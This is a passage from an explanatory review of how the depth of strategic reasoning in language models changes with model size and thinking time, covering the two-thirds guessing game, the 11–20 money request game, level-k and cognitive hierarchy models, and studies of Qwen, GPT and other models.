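# How the depth of strategic reasoning in language models changes with model size and reasoning compute

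## Strategic depth, model size and thinking time: the basic ideas

Strategic reasoning is reasoning about situations where the outcome depends on other people's choices as well as one's own. For example, a shopkeeper setting a price has to guess what a rival will charge, while the rival is guessing too. The shopkeeper can act on that first guess, or go on to consider what price the rival expects from her, and what the rival thinks she expects. The number of such steps behind a choice is the player's strategic depth. Economists have used games to measure it in human volunteers since the 1990s, and in the last few years researchers have tested large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) on the same games.

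Developers have scaled language models in two ways, by building larger ones and by training them to write out long reasoning before they answer. Researchers do not yet know how far either change deepens strategic reasoning, or whether deeper reasoning leads to better play. Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, list trading, supply chains and negotiation among the jobs in which AI agents must anticipate others. They add that people who use a strategically stronger model may be able to exploit those who rely on a weaker one.

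### The guessing game

Researchers most often measure depth with a guessing game. All players pick a number from 0 to 100 at the same time, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. Economists also call it the beauty contest, after a passage in which John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper competition where readers try to pick the faces that other readers will find prettiest.

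A player who gives no thought to the others might pick any number, and such picks average 50. That is the level-0 anchor, the point from which one counts the steps. Someone who expects an average of 50 does best to guess two-thirds of it, 33.3. Someone who expects everybody else to have got that far should guess 22.2, and one further step gives 14.8. After k steps the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k. (Strictly, a player's own number moves the average a little, so the best guess in a small group lies slightly lower. Experimenters usually ignore this.)

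Each of these guesses is a best response: the choice that pays most against a given expectation of what others will do. The ladder shrinks toward 0 without arriving there, and 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing theirs alone. To see why nothing else qualifies, suppose that some players choose positive numbers, and look at whoever has chosen the highest. Two-thirds of the average must lie below that number, so this player could improve her chances by going lower. Only when everyone is at 0 does the argument run out. (If the rules allow only whole numbers, everyone choosing 1 is an equilibrium as well.)

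Players can also reach 0 by reasoning down from 100 instead of 50. The average cannot exceed 100, so two-thirds of it cannot exceed 66.7, and a higher guess never helps. Players who know that everyone has seen this can rule out guesses above 44.4, then above 29.6, and so on. Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, used the two-thirds multiplier partly because it lets an experimenter tell whether players start from 50 or 100. She concluded that 100 was not a plausible starting point for most of her subjects, which is why the usual ladder begins at 50.

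Turning the ladder around gives a depth for any guess:

k = ln(guess / 50) / ln(2/3)

*K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to put people and language models on one scale. Its human results come from Nagel and from a 2002 collection of laboratory and newspaper contests by Bosch-Domènech and colleagues. The mean guess in the laboratory was 35.13, which gives a depth of ln(35.13/50) / ln(2/3) = −0.353 / −0.405 ≈ 0.87. Game theorists guessed 17.15 on average, which gives a depth of 2.64 (the paper prints 2.63).

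The formula is useful but can mislead. Its result depends on the multiplier. If the target is 0.8 of the average, as in the version that Zhang and colleagues gave their models, a guess of 40 is exactly one step, while in the two-thirds game it is about half a step. A guess above 50 gets a negative depth, and a guess of 0 gets an infinite one. The depth of the average guess can also differ from the average depth of the players. If half of a group in the two-thirds game guesses 50 and the other half guesses 22.2, their depths are 0 and 2, with a mean of 1, but the group's mean guess of 36.1 gives a depth of only 0.80. A depth calculated from a mean guess can understate the players' mean depth but never overstates it.

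### Models of limited reasoning

The ladder is one case of the level-k model, in which a level-0 player does not reason about others and a level-k player best-responds to opponents it assumes are level k−1. Players in this model therefore never expect to meet an equal. A level-5 player also ignores the possibility that some opponents have hardly thought at all, which seems an odd oversight for a sophisticated person.

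Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, repair this by letting each player expect a mixture of all the lower levels. They assume that the levels in a population follow a Poisson distribution,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τ^k / k!

where f(k) is the share of players at level k and τ is the mean number of steps, here called the average depth. The share at level k is τ/k times the share at level k−1, so further steps become rarer and rarer, as one would expect if working memory limits how far people can go. A level-k player knows the true proportions of the levels below and ignores everyone else: the weight on level h is f(h) divided by the sum f(0) + … + f(k−1).

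With τ = 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40% of opponents to be level-0 and 60% to be level-1. The player therefore expects an average of 40 and guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 in the level-k model. The gap widens at higher levels. A level-3 player guesses 23.9 instead of 14.8, and no player at any level guesses below about 22.3 when τ = 1.5.

So a guess near 22 could come from someone who reasons two steps and stops, or from a very deep reasoner who correctly expects most others to reason only a few steps. A choice shows how many steps a player used given her beliefs about the others, but not how many she could have managed. This will matter a great deal for language models, which may well know how people usually play.

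Level-k and cognitive hierarchy models both keep best response and drop the assumption that players' beliefs about each other are correct. Quantal response equilibrium, as Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, explain, makes the opposite trade. Beliefs are correct, but players choose with noise, so that better-paying actions are likelier without being certain. In the usual logit form, the probability of action a is

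P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(b))

where U(a) is the expected payoff of a, the sum runs over all available actions b, and λ is the precision parameter. At λ = 0 the player picks at random. As λ grows without limit, the choice becomes a best response. With two actions worth 1 and 0, the better one has probability 0.50 at λ = 0, 0.73 at λ = 1 and 0.993 at λ = 5.

Noise and shallow reasoning can look alike in the data. Evans and Prokopenko fitted several models to human guesses and tested them on guesses they had held back. Quantal response equilibrium predicted those guesses better than both level-k and cognitive hierarchy in all six groups of players. However, their level-k model left out errors, which put it at a disadvantage because it predicted a single number for everyone at a given level. By contrast, Kader and Lee collect 100 independent answers from each language model, treat every answer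 as a level-k guess plus random noise, and estimate what shares of the answers belong to levels 0 to 4 and to equilibrium play.

### The 11–20 money request game

The guessing game and its solution very likely appear in language models' training text. Partly for that reason, *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a less famous game, which the economists Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

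Asking for 20 guarantees the most, so it is the obvious choice for a player who isn't thinking about the opponent. The best response to 20 is 19, which earns 39, and the best response to 19 is 18. The pattern continues, so depth equals 20 minus the request. Because the arithmetic is easy and there is little doubt about the level-0 choice, the game is a useful check on results from the guessing game.

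Its equilibrium is also different, because it is a set of probabilities rather than a fixed pair of requests. A player who expects 11 cannot undercut it and does best to go back to 20, so any fixed pair leaves someone with a reason to change. Asking for 20 earns 20 for certain, so every other request in the mix must also earn 20 on average. For 19, this requires the opponent to ask for 20 one time in twenty. For 18, it requires the opponent to ask for 19 one time in ten. Continuing the calculation gives 5% for a request of 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, 25% for 16 and the remaining 25% for 15. Requests of 14 or less earn under 20 on average against this mix, so they are not part of it. A player who reasons nine steps down from 20 therefore asks for 11, which is outside the equilibrium, whereas each further step in the guessing game leads closer to the equilibrium of 0.

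### How deep people usually go

Nagel ran the two-thirds game with 67 people in four sessions, with a prize of 20 Deutschmarks (about $13) a round. In the first round, the mean guess was 36.73 and nobody chose 0. Almost half of the guesses were near the numbers reached by one or two steps of reasoning, and no more than about a tenth reflected three or more steps. Two-thirds of the mean was about 25, so the people who stopped after two steps came close to the winning number.

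Guesses fell over the next three rounds as players saw the results. In one session, the median went from 33 to 10. Nagel found no sign that players were reasoning more deeply. When she counted steps from the previous round's average instead of from 50, the most common choice stayed at two steps. The players were adjusting to what they had just seen. When a language model plays repeated rounds, falling guesses could likewise be mistaken for deeper reasoning.

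Camerer and colleagues fitted their model to 24 sets of guessing-game data. Their estimates of τ have a median of 1.30 and a mean of 1.61 (the paper's introduction gives 1.61 as the median), and vary a good deal between groups of players. The table shows some of these groups. Its third column applies the depth formula to the mean guess, and the other figures are from their paper.

| Group | Mean guess | Depth by formula | Average depth (τ) |
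|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 37.9 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| 80-year-olds | 37.0 | 0.74 | 1.1 |
| US high-school students | 32.5 | 1.06 | 1.6 |
| Economics PhDs | 27.4 | 1.48 | 2.3 |
| Portfolio managers | 24.3 | 1.78 | 2.8 |
| Newspaper readers | 23.0 | 1.92 | 3.0 |
| Game theorists | 19.1 | 2.37 | 3.7 |

The two measures rank these groups in the same order, but τ is about one and a half times as large as the depth given by the formula. Players in the cognitive hierarchy model expect some opponents to be shallow, so they guess higher at each level, and it takes more steps to account for the same average guess. A depth of 2 by formula is therefore a different finding from an average depth of 2, and comparisons between papers on language models can easily go wrong by treating them as the same.

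Training and self-selection evidently help. The game theorists knew the subject, and the newspaper readers had chosen to enter a contest. Stakes may matter too. In a variant with its equilibrium at 72, raising the stake from $1 to $4 roughly doubled the estimate of τ. Camerer and colleagues take this as a clue that people weigh the effort of further thought against its benefit. Across 60 estimates for other kinds of games, they found a median τ of 1.55, and they suggest 1.5 as a working value for untested games.

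In the 11–20 game, people appear to go further. Gao and colleagues report that the typical request among the 108 players in Arad and Rubinstein's original experiment was 17, or three steps. This difference probably shouldn't be given much weight, because a step in that game means subtracting one, while a step in the guessing game means working out two-thirds of an awkward number. Kader and Lee also point to earlier evidence that human strategic reasoning can differ from game to game. The broader pattern is less in doubt. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* surveys several experimental and field studies in which people's first responses often depart systematically from equilibrium and level-k or cognitive hierarchy models often predict them better.

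### Model size and thinking time

A language model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. The names of some openly released models include this number. Gao and colleagues, for example, tested Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Developers of the leading commercial models mostly don't disclose parameter counts, so comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 means comparing two generations of models that differ in training data and methods, and possibly in size.

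Test-time compute is the computation used to produce one answer. Models write text in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a word, and each token takes a pass through the network. If the network uses all its parameters on every token, each pass takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a larger model uses more compute to write a text of the same length. Researchers mostly measure test-time compute by counting thinking tokens, the ones a model writes before its final answer. A thinking budget is the number of thinking tokens the model is allowed or required to use.

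A standard model has not been specifically trained to reason at length before answering, though it will write some reasoning if asked to think step by step. A reasoning model has had this training, usually through reinforcement learning that rewards chains of thought that lead to good answers. Kader and Lee make this distinction when they compare the reasoning models OpenAI's o1, Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking with the standard models GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

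A larger thinking budget lets a trained model write more without changing its weights. Its effect is easy to confuse with that of reasoning training, since a reasoning model usually writes far more than a standard one. If the reasoning model also reasons more steps deep, the cause may be the skill it acquired in training, the extra tokens, or both. Only an experiment that holds the weights fixed and varies the budget can isolate the effect of the extra tokens. The distinction between standard and reasoning models has also become less clear. Kader and Lee remark that standard models released after the first reasoning models have probably learned from reasoning-style material, and perhaps from the reasoning models themselves.

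Experimenters can also add computation from outside the model. In Zhang and colleagues' method, a program calls the model repeatedly, first to predict what each opponent will do if they reason at a lower level, and then to choose a reply. A test of the guessing game used about 125,000 tokens this way, compared with 15,000 when the model was simply asked for an answer, and almost all of the extra tokens were input. The program fixes the number of steps in advance, so the resulting depth is weak evidence of how far the model would have reasoned by itself.

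### Depth, equilibrium and payoff

More parameters or more tokens might deepen a model's reasoning, bring its choices closer to equilibrium, or increase its payoff. These are separate outcomes, and even in simple games one can occur without the others.

Equilibrium play sometimes takes very little depth. When only two people play the guessing game, the lower number always wins, so one step of reasoning is enough to see that 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does. Groups can also come close to equilibrium with little depth. Camerer and colleagues estimate an average depth of only about 0.7 for a market-entry game, in which players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of them. Even so, the number of entrants tends to be near the equilibrium number on the first try, with some excess entry into the smallest markets.

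Researchers also need other measures for games that involve more than choosing a single number. They often measure closeness to equilibrium by exploitability, which is how much players could gain by departing from a proposed pair of strategies. In games with successive moves, they can test how many moves from the end a model can manage backward induction, the method of solving a game from its last move to its first.

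A player's payoff depends on who else is playing. In Nagel's first round the best guess was about 25. Someone who reasoned one step further than most and guessed 14.8 missed by more, and a guess of 0 would have missed by more still, because almost everyone else guessed well above it. Reasoning well from a mistaken view of the opponents has the same effect. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (Ebrahimi, Ilami and colleagues, 2026) analyses players who see only a selective sample of the other players, and finds cases in which the deepest reasoners do worse than moderate ones.

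## Four views of what scale and reasoning compute do

Suppose a new language model chooses 17 in the 11–20 game where its smaller predecessor chose 19. It may have become better at thinking through what other players will do, or it may have been trained on more text about this game. The gain may disappear in a different game, or it may be real but still earn the model less money. Researchers have developed each of these interpretations into a general view, although few hold only one.

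### The capability view

The case for steady growth in depth comes mainly from Kader and Lee, and runs roughly as follows.

1. Reasoning several steps deep means repeating one simple task: given what the others will choose, find the best reply.
2. Standard models can often do this task once, when someone tells them the others' choices. They struggle when they have to work out those choices themselves.
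3. Reasoning training teaches a model to split a problem into small steps, try several approaches and catch its own mistakes.
4. Therefore reasoning training deepens strategic reasoning, and models that get better still at such chains will go deeper still.

Kader and Lee also argue by analogy that a reasoning model may move towards equilibrium within a single answer by refining a first guess, much as even standard models do when they see the results of earlier rounds. This analogy is weaker than the main argument, since Nagel's players also lowered their guesses without any sign of deeper reasoning.

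Their comparison is between standard and reasoning models, so it doesn't directly concern size. But the idea of a chain also suggests why size could matter. If a model gets each step right with probability r, and an error at any step spoils the answer, the probability of getting k steps right is r^k. At r = 0.90 this falls below one half at the seventh step. At r = 0.99 it does so only at the sixty-ninth. A fairly small gain in reliability could therefore produce a large gain in depth. (The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard and that errors are independent. A model that notices its mistakes would do better.)

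### The recall view

Other researchers doubt that the models are carrying out these steps at all. Their argument starts from the training text.

1. The text contains the famous games many times over, together with their solutions, in textbooks, research papers and exam answers.
2. A model that recognises one of these games can give the solution without working through the payoffs.
3. Larger models retain more of this text and retrieve better answers from it.
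4. So deeper play by a larger model in a famous game doesn't show that the model computed anything.

Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, use the term "semantic lookup" for a model going from the name of a game to the action that usually accompanies it. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, points out that people playing a game in the laboratory have to work it out with limited memory and attention, and usually fall short of the solution. A model that retrieves the solution skips that work, so its better answer is not evidence of deeper reasoning. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, extends the idea to depth of reasoning, claiming that a model retrieves a level that goes with the type of game and keeps to it as the game proceeds, and that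 larger models retrieve higher levels.

Neither Teo nor Nie and colleagues claim that language models can only recall. Teo accepts the objection that reasoning models visibly compute, often for thousands of tokens, but replies that what matters is the kind of limit on that computation. People are limited by working memory and attention, while a model is limited by its compute budget, the amount of text it can handle at once and the range of its training. Nie and colleagues accept that further training on small, freshly generated games can teach a model to compute approximate equilibria in somewhat larger ones.

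Kader and Lee, who are in the other camp, report a result that gives the recall view some support. When the multiplier in the guessing game is 4/3 instead of 2/3, each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 66.7, then 88.9, then the maximum of 100. A player who computes needs only three steps to reach the maximum, but Kader and Lee's models did badly. They suspect that the training text mostly covers versions where the numbers go down. However, their human comparison group also seemed to reason shallowly in this version, which is hard to attribute to training text. The upward game may be harder to work out, or a poorer measure of depth.

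### The uneven-returns view

In *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025) focus more on whether size and longer reasoning reliably help than on whether models compute. They report that some smaller models match or beat larger ones, that the leading model changes with the type of game, and that longer chains of thought do not consistently lead to better choices. They conclude that size is not the only factor, and that training data, model structure and the context of the game probably matter a great deal.

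They also suggest why extra thinking can be wasted. Models have characteristic styles of reasoning. One is maximin, which means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and another is estimating what the opponent will do and responding to that. In one of their cooperation games, two players who cooperate get 8 each, and a player who cooperates alone gets 0. The safe action gives 7 or 5, depending on the other player. Maximin always selects the safe action, because its worst outcome is 5 rather than 0. A model that reasons this way could write pages about worst cases without estimating whether the other player is likely to cooperate.

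An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), makes the related argument that asking a model to think step by step can give a weak reasoner a useful structure but can distract a stronger one that already has its own way of working. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) reports a similar result from GTBench, a 2024 benchmark of ten games, where elaborate reasoning prompts did not always help.

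The comparison across model families is weak because the families also differ in training. A small model from one company can beat a large one from another even if size always helps when everything else is equal. The finding about step-by-step prompts comes from standard models, and prompting them is different from giving a trained reasoning model more tokens. Jia and colleagues also find that reasoning models rank highest overall, so their position is compatible with large gains from training.

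### The matching view

The level-k tradition in economics offers a reason to care less about depth in the first place.

1. The best choice depends on what the opponents will do. Against opponents who all reason k steps, the best depth is k + 1.
2. Most people reason only a step or two.
3. So a player who goes much deeper, or who plays the equilibrium, will often do worse against people than one who judges them correctly.

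In the 11–20 game, reasoning one step too far can more than halve a player's earnings. Against an opponent who reasons one step and asks for 19, a player who reasons two steps asks for 18 and earns 38, while a player who reasons three steps asks for 17 and earns 17. A player who ignores the opponent and asks for the maximum earns 20.

*LLMs as Strategic Agents* (Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli, 2025) divides strategic thinking into a belief about what the others will do, an evaluation of the possible actions, and a choice that follows from both. On the authors' account, equilibrium play or great depth of reasoning is not enough to show that a model is reasoning strategically, because either can be a poor reply to the actual opponent.

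The premise about people has held up well. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports first suggestions in the two-thirds game that closely resemble the opening guesses of Nagel's players. Models tend to guess lower than people, and in a guessing-game experiment Teo cites, Alekseenko and colleagues found that the leading models they tested guessed far lower. But how deeply people reason can also change with the opponent. In another experiment Teo cites, by Barak and Costa-Gomes, people chose lower numbers against language models than against other people. A model that plays as if it faced an ordinary group of people could then reason too shallowly and get the wrong answer.

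Depth still matters on this view. Kader and Lee agree that higher-order reasoning doesn't always bring a better outcome, but point to the two-person guessing game as an exception. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) treats depth as a safety matter, because a deeper agent can exploit a shallower one. A player who can reason five steps can choose to stop at two, but a player limited to two steps can't counter an opponent who reasons three.

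### Which views can be true together

The capability and matching views fit together easily. Let c be the largest number of steps that a model can carry out, and b the depth it expects of its opponents. A level-k player then shows a depth of

min(c, b + 1)

The capability view is mostly about c, and the matching view is mostly about b. A strong model that shows two steps of reasoning against people may just have a low b. If someone tells it that its opponents reason five steps deep, it should show six, provided it can.

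The capability and recall views disagree about what causes deeper play, but under both, larger models should appear to reason more deeply in famous games. Testing more models on those games therefore can't settle the disagreement. Testing them on unfamiliar games can, provided the games really are unfamiliar. Teo proposes that experimenters search the major public training datasets for a game's payoffs and names before using it, so that nobody can explain away the result afterwards.

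Unevenness would be expected if models relied heavily on recall, since the training text covers some games far better than others. It is also compatible with a modest form of the capability view, in which depth rises on average but with many exceptions. It contradicts the claim that every increase in size or reasoning compute adds depth.

If recall and matching are combined, larger models might not do better against people. They might be more likely to remember the equilibrium, which is often a bad choice against human players. However, the training text also describes how people play, so a model could instead recall the right belief about its opponents. Recall of how people play makes one test harder to interpret. Teo expects a model's own shortfalls from the solution not to depend on how the experimenter describes the opponent. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli report that models do adjust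 their choices to the opponent's identity, but the models could be either reasoning about the opponent or remembering that people guess high.

### Where their predictions differ

The table shows what each view implies for eight questions. Some entries go beyond what each view's proponents have written, especially for the matching view, which economists developed to describe people.

| Question | Capability | Recall | Uneven returns | Matching |
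|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Larger models go deeper, in new games too | Larger models go deeper in famous games, much less in new ones | Size alone doesn't order models | Capacity may grow while the depth shown stays the same |
| Reasoning training | A clear gain that carries over to new games | A gain that shrinks with distance from the training material | A gain in some games and not in others | Helps if beliefs about opponents improve |
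| Limit of depth | Reliability per step sets it, so it rises with capability | Compute, context length and training set it | It differs from game to game | Models stop early against shallow opponents |
| Look-ahead | The induction horizon lengthens as models improve | Models know the usual advice but don't work back from the end | Skill in guessing games is a poor guide | Backward induction pays only if opponents will follow it too |
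| Thinking budget | More tokens allow more steps | Little effect in famous games, more in new ones | No reliable gain, and sometimes harm | Helps only if it improves the estimate of the opponent |
| Recall | Removing names and stories costs little | Removing them costs a great deal | The cost varies with model and context | The loss may be knowledge of how people play |
| Attribution | Better reasoning explains most of the gain | Exposure to similar games explains it | Training methods, style and context explain much of it | Changed beliefs about opponents explain part of it |
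| Payoff | Deeper players exploit shallower ones | Recalled equilibria do badly against people | No steady link between depth and payoff | Payoff peaks one step above the opponent |

Testing look-ahead is a promising way to separate recall from computation. In a public goods game, players repeatedly decide how much to put into a shared pot, and a selfish player puts in nothing in the last round because there is no future cooperation to protect. A model can recall that cooperation makes more sense in a game with no fixed end, but to act on the fact that a round is the last, it has to take account of where it is in the game. Teo found that a family of fairly small models showed this recall but did not act on the last round, and allows that larger models may do both.

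An apparent limit of depth may be a limit of the game rather than the model. The 11–20 game has room for only nine steps below 20, and *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* notes that many of the games in use cannot reveal depth beyond some point. Gains in measured depth are also hard to attribute, because a model that has become better at multiplying by two-thirds will look deeper in the guessing game even if it understands other players no better than before.

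Cases where a model thinks for longer and earns less will also be hard to interpret. The model may have reasoned badly, as the uneven-returns view suggests, or it may have reasoned well but overestimated how deeply its opponents reason, as the matching view suggests. An experimenter can distinguish these explanations by telling the model how its opponents choose. If it then picks the best reply, the error was in its beliefs about its opponents.

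## Does a larger model reason more steps deep?

The best way to test the effect of size is to compare models from a single family, which a developer has trained on much the same text with much the same methods. Differences between a model with 3 billion parameters (3B) and one with 32 billion are then mostly due to size. Almost all such evidence comes from openly released models, whose sizes are public, and researchers have mostly tested fairly small ones.

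### Guesses across the Qwen 2.5 family

Teo tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5B to 32B parameters, with and without instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Each model played at five temperatures (a setting for how random its word choices are), at two levels of numerical precision, and under neutral, cooperative and competitive wording, for a total of 360 combinations.

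In the two-thirds guessing game, guesses fell steadily from 0.5B to 1.5B, 7B and 14B at three of the five temperatures, and less regularly at the other two. A lower guess counts as more steps of reasoning, so Teo concludes that depth rises with size up to 14B. The exceptions were the 3B model, which guessed about 0.91, and the 32B model, which guessed 44.44 at every temperature with almost no variation. The table converts these guesses to depths with the usual formula.

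| Model | Precision | Guess | Depth by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | four-bit | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | eight-bit | 44.51 | 0.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | sixteen-bit | 39.16 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | not specified | 44.44 | 0.29 |

Teo treats the 3B model's 0.91 as an artefact. Taken at face value, it would mean that the 3B model reasons ten steps deep while the 32B model barely reasons at all. The ten steps disappear when the same 3B model runs at higher precision, with more bits storing each weight. Four-bit storage rounds the weights coarsely so that the model fits on a smaller computer. This rounding can damage a model, but it is hard to see how it could add nine steps of reasoning.

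The formula makes the problem worse because it turns small differences between guesses near 0 into differences of several steps. A guess of 1 gives a depth of 9.6, and a guess of 0.1 gives 15.3. Any model that guesses a number close to 0 will appear to reason extremely deeply, whether it reasoned step by step, remembered the equilibrium or malfunctioned.

By the formula, the 32B model's guess of 44.44 is shallower than the average laboratory guess, which has a depth of 0.87. However, 44.44 is also 100 × (2/3)², so the model may have reasoned two steps deep, starting from the maximum of 100. Nagel ruled out 100 as the starting point for most of her human players, but a language model need not start where people do. Size makes no difference under either interpretation, since the 3B model guesses almost the same number at eight-bit precision and goes slightly deeper at sixteen-bit precision.

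The statistical support for the rise up to 14B is also weaker than it looks. Teo gives a p-value of 0.042, which is the chance that four sizes would fall into exactly the predicted order at random (1 in 24). But these four sizes are the ones left after excluding the two exceptions, and the p-value doesn't account for that selection. If any two of the six sizes can be dropped after seeing the results, 207 of the 720 possible orderings (29%) leave four sizes in the predicted order. There was a good reason to drop the 3B model at four-bit precision, but dropping the largest model is harder to justify in a test of whether larger models reason more deeply.

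### Following what others contribute

The second measure comes from a public goods game in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round. Every token in the shared pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player. Teo told the model how much the other three would each put in, from 0 to 20 in steps of 2, and asked it 20 times at each level how much it would contribute. The slope of its answers is the number of tokens the model adds for each extra token from the others.

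Across temperatures, the slope was 0.12–0.23 for the 1.5B model, 0.25–0.34 for the 7B model and 0.47–0.70 for the 32B model. Among people who cooperate only if others do, slopes are about 0.5 to 0.7. The difference between the 1.5B and 32B slopes is at least twice its standard error at every temperature. It is less certain that the 7B model falls between them, because its standard errors are more than half as large as its slopes.

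This slope is closer to a measure of reciprocity than of depth of reasoning, though Teo treats it as the game's counterpart to depth. A player loses 0.6 tokens for each token they put in the pot, whatever the others do. If the others each put in 12, a player who matches them loses 7.2 tokens that round. A player who only wants tokens from the current round should therefore always contribute nothing, which gives a slope of 0, and would reach that answer with one step of reasoning or ten. A selfish player who reasons deeply would have the same slope as a model that ignores the information.

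Matching others might still be strategic in a ten-round game, since it could encourage them to keep contributing. The slope can't show how many steps of reasoning are behind such a plan. It does show that the larger models take account of what they have just read about the other players, which they must do to best-respond to anyone.

Contributions also did not move steadily towards the equilibrium of 0 as model size increased. For the instruction-tuned models under neutral wording, the average final-round contribution was 9.8 tokens at 0.5B, 15.6 at 7B and 8.0 at 32B.

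### Guessing again after seeing the results

Natarajkumar, Ito and Hadfi gave four of the same models, from 1.5B to 14B, a guessing game with several rounds (in the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Players picked a number from 0 to 200, and the target was half the average. The level-0 anchor is the midpoint, 100, and each step of reasoning halves the guess.

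In the first experiment, four copies of one model played each other for five rounds, and the results were averaged over ten such games. The 1.5B and 3B models hardly changed their guesses from round to round, even when the prompt asked them to think step by step. The 7B and 14B models started with lower guesses and kept lowering them, and they did so faster when asked to think step by step. The 3B model guessed somewhat better than the 1.5B model throughout, but the larger change came between 3B and 7B, where the models began to use what had happened in earlier rounds.

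The authors take falling guesses as a sign of deepening reasoning, which is not what Nagel found in people. Their second experiment, in which the four sizes played each other, allows a check. The average guess went from 106 to 70, 38.75, 26.5 and finally 19.25. Counted from the previous round's average, as Nagel counted, each fall is worth between 0.5 and 0.9 of a step. So the group as a whole came a long way down without ever going a full step beyond the last result. (An average over four sizes could hide a deeper player among them.)

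Before each round of this experiment, every model also predicted the average. The figures do not support Natarajkumar and colleagues' claim that the larger models predicted it more accurately. The predictions missed by 31.0 on average for the 1.5B model, 14.3 for 3B, 22.3 for 7B and 19.3 for 14B. From the second round on, only the 3B model did better than repeating the previous average, which would have missed by 21.7. These numbers may come from a single game, since every average is a multiple of 0.25, as it would be with four players choosing whole numbers. They are too few to show that the 3B model really was the best forecaster.

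The larger models had a clearer advantage in acting on their predictions. The 1.5B model often predicted an average and then guessed above it, although the target was half the average. The 7B and 14B models' guesses were consistent with their reported intentions. Size seems to have helped these models base their guesses on their predictions, which is the first step of strategic reasoning.

### Low requests that look deep

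Steps are easier to count in the 11–20 game, because each shekel below 20 is one step. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3, the successor to Qwen 2.5, on this game with the models' optional thinking mode switched off. It measures how far each model's requests were from those of Arad and Rubinstein's human players, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (all the model's requests at one end of the range and all the humans' at the other). The table also gives the models' contributions in the last round of a public goods game, as a share of the maximum possible.

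| Qwen3 size | Distance from human requests | Final contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.637 | 1.00 |
| 8B | 0.576 | 1.00 |
| 14B | 0.218 | 0.50 |
| 32B | 0.062 | 0.00 |

Bin Tareaf concludes that strategic depth improves with size in this family. But a model's distance from human choices doesn't measure its depth, because the model can ask for either more or less than people do. The two smallest models were 0.576 away, and they were almost certainly asking for very little. A model that always asked for 20 could be that far away only if the average human request were 14.8, and the most common request was 17. Measured against the human choices that Arad and Rubinstein published, a player who always asks for 12 is exactly 0.576 away.

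A request of 12 counts as eight steps, so counting steps alone would rank the 8B model as a much deeper reasoner than the 32B model. The smaller model much more likely misunderstood the game, because asking for 12 earns the bonus only if the other player asks for 13, which hardly anyone does.

The same trap appeared in the first generation of these studies. In early 2024, Gao and colleagues put the game to eight models 1,000 times each. GPT-4 mostly asked for 19 or 20, which is one step or none, while the requests of the older GPT-3.5 were spread over every level. By the count of steps, the more advanced model had become shallower. When the researchers asked the models to explain themselves, however, GPT-3.5 often justified 12, 15 or 16 as the highest request that was sure to make a profit, when the right answer to that question is 20. Its apparent depth came at least partly from misreading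 the rules. (GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in more than size.)

The 32B Qwen3 model is the only one in the table whose depth one can estimate with some confidence. Its distance of 0.062 means its average request was within about 0.6 shekels of the human average of 17.1, so it reasoned about three steps deep on average, as people do. Even this result depends on the set-up, since the share of its requests at exactly 17 varied by up to 44 percentage points across prompts and settings.

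Qwen 2.5 shows no such improvement in this game. Its 7B model was 0.166 away from people and its 14B model 0.224, the same distance as a player who always asks for 19. The public goods results are even less consistent. In Bin Tareaf's version, final contributions rose from 48% of the maximum at 7B to 79% at 14B. In Teo's, with the same number of players, rounds and tokens, they fell from 78% to 62%. Since these two studies found opposite effects of size with the same pair of models, a difference between two neighbouring sizes in a single study is weak evidence of an effect of size.

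### Winnings in larger and newer models

Comparisons that include models above 32B parameters mostly measure how much a model wins. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger et al., 2026), ten openly released models of 3B to 70B parameters played one another in five single-round games, 300 times per pairing. Larger models tended to win more, but the correlation between size and score was only 0.37.

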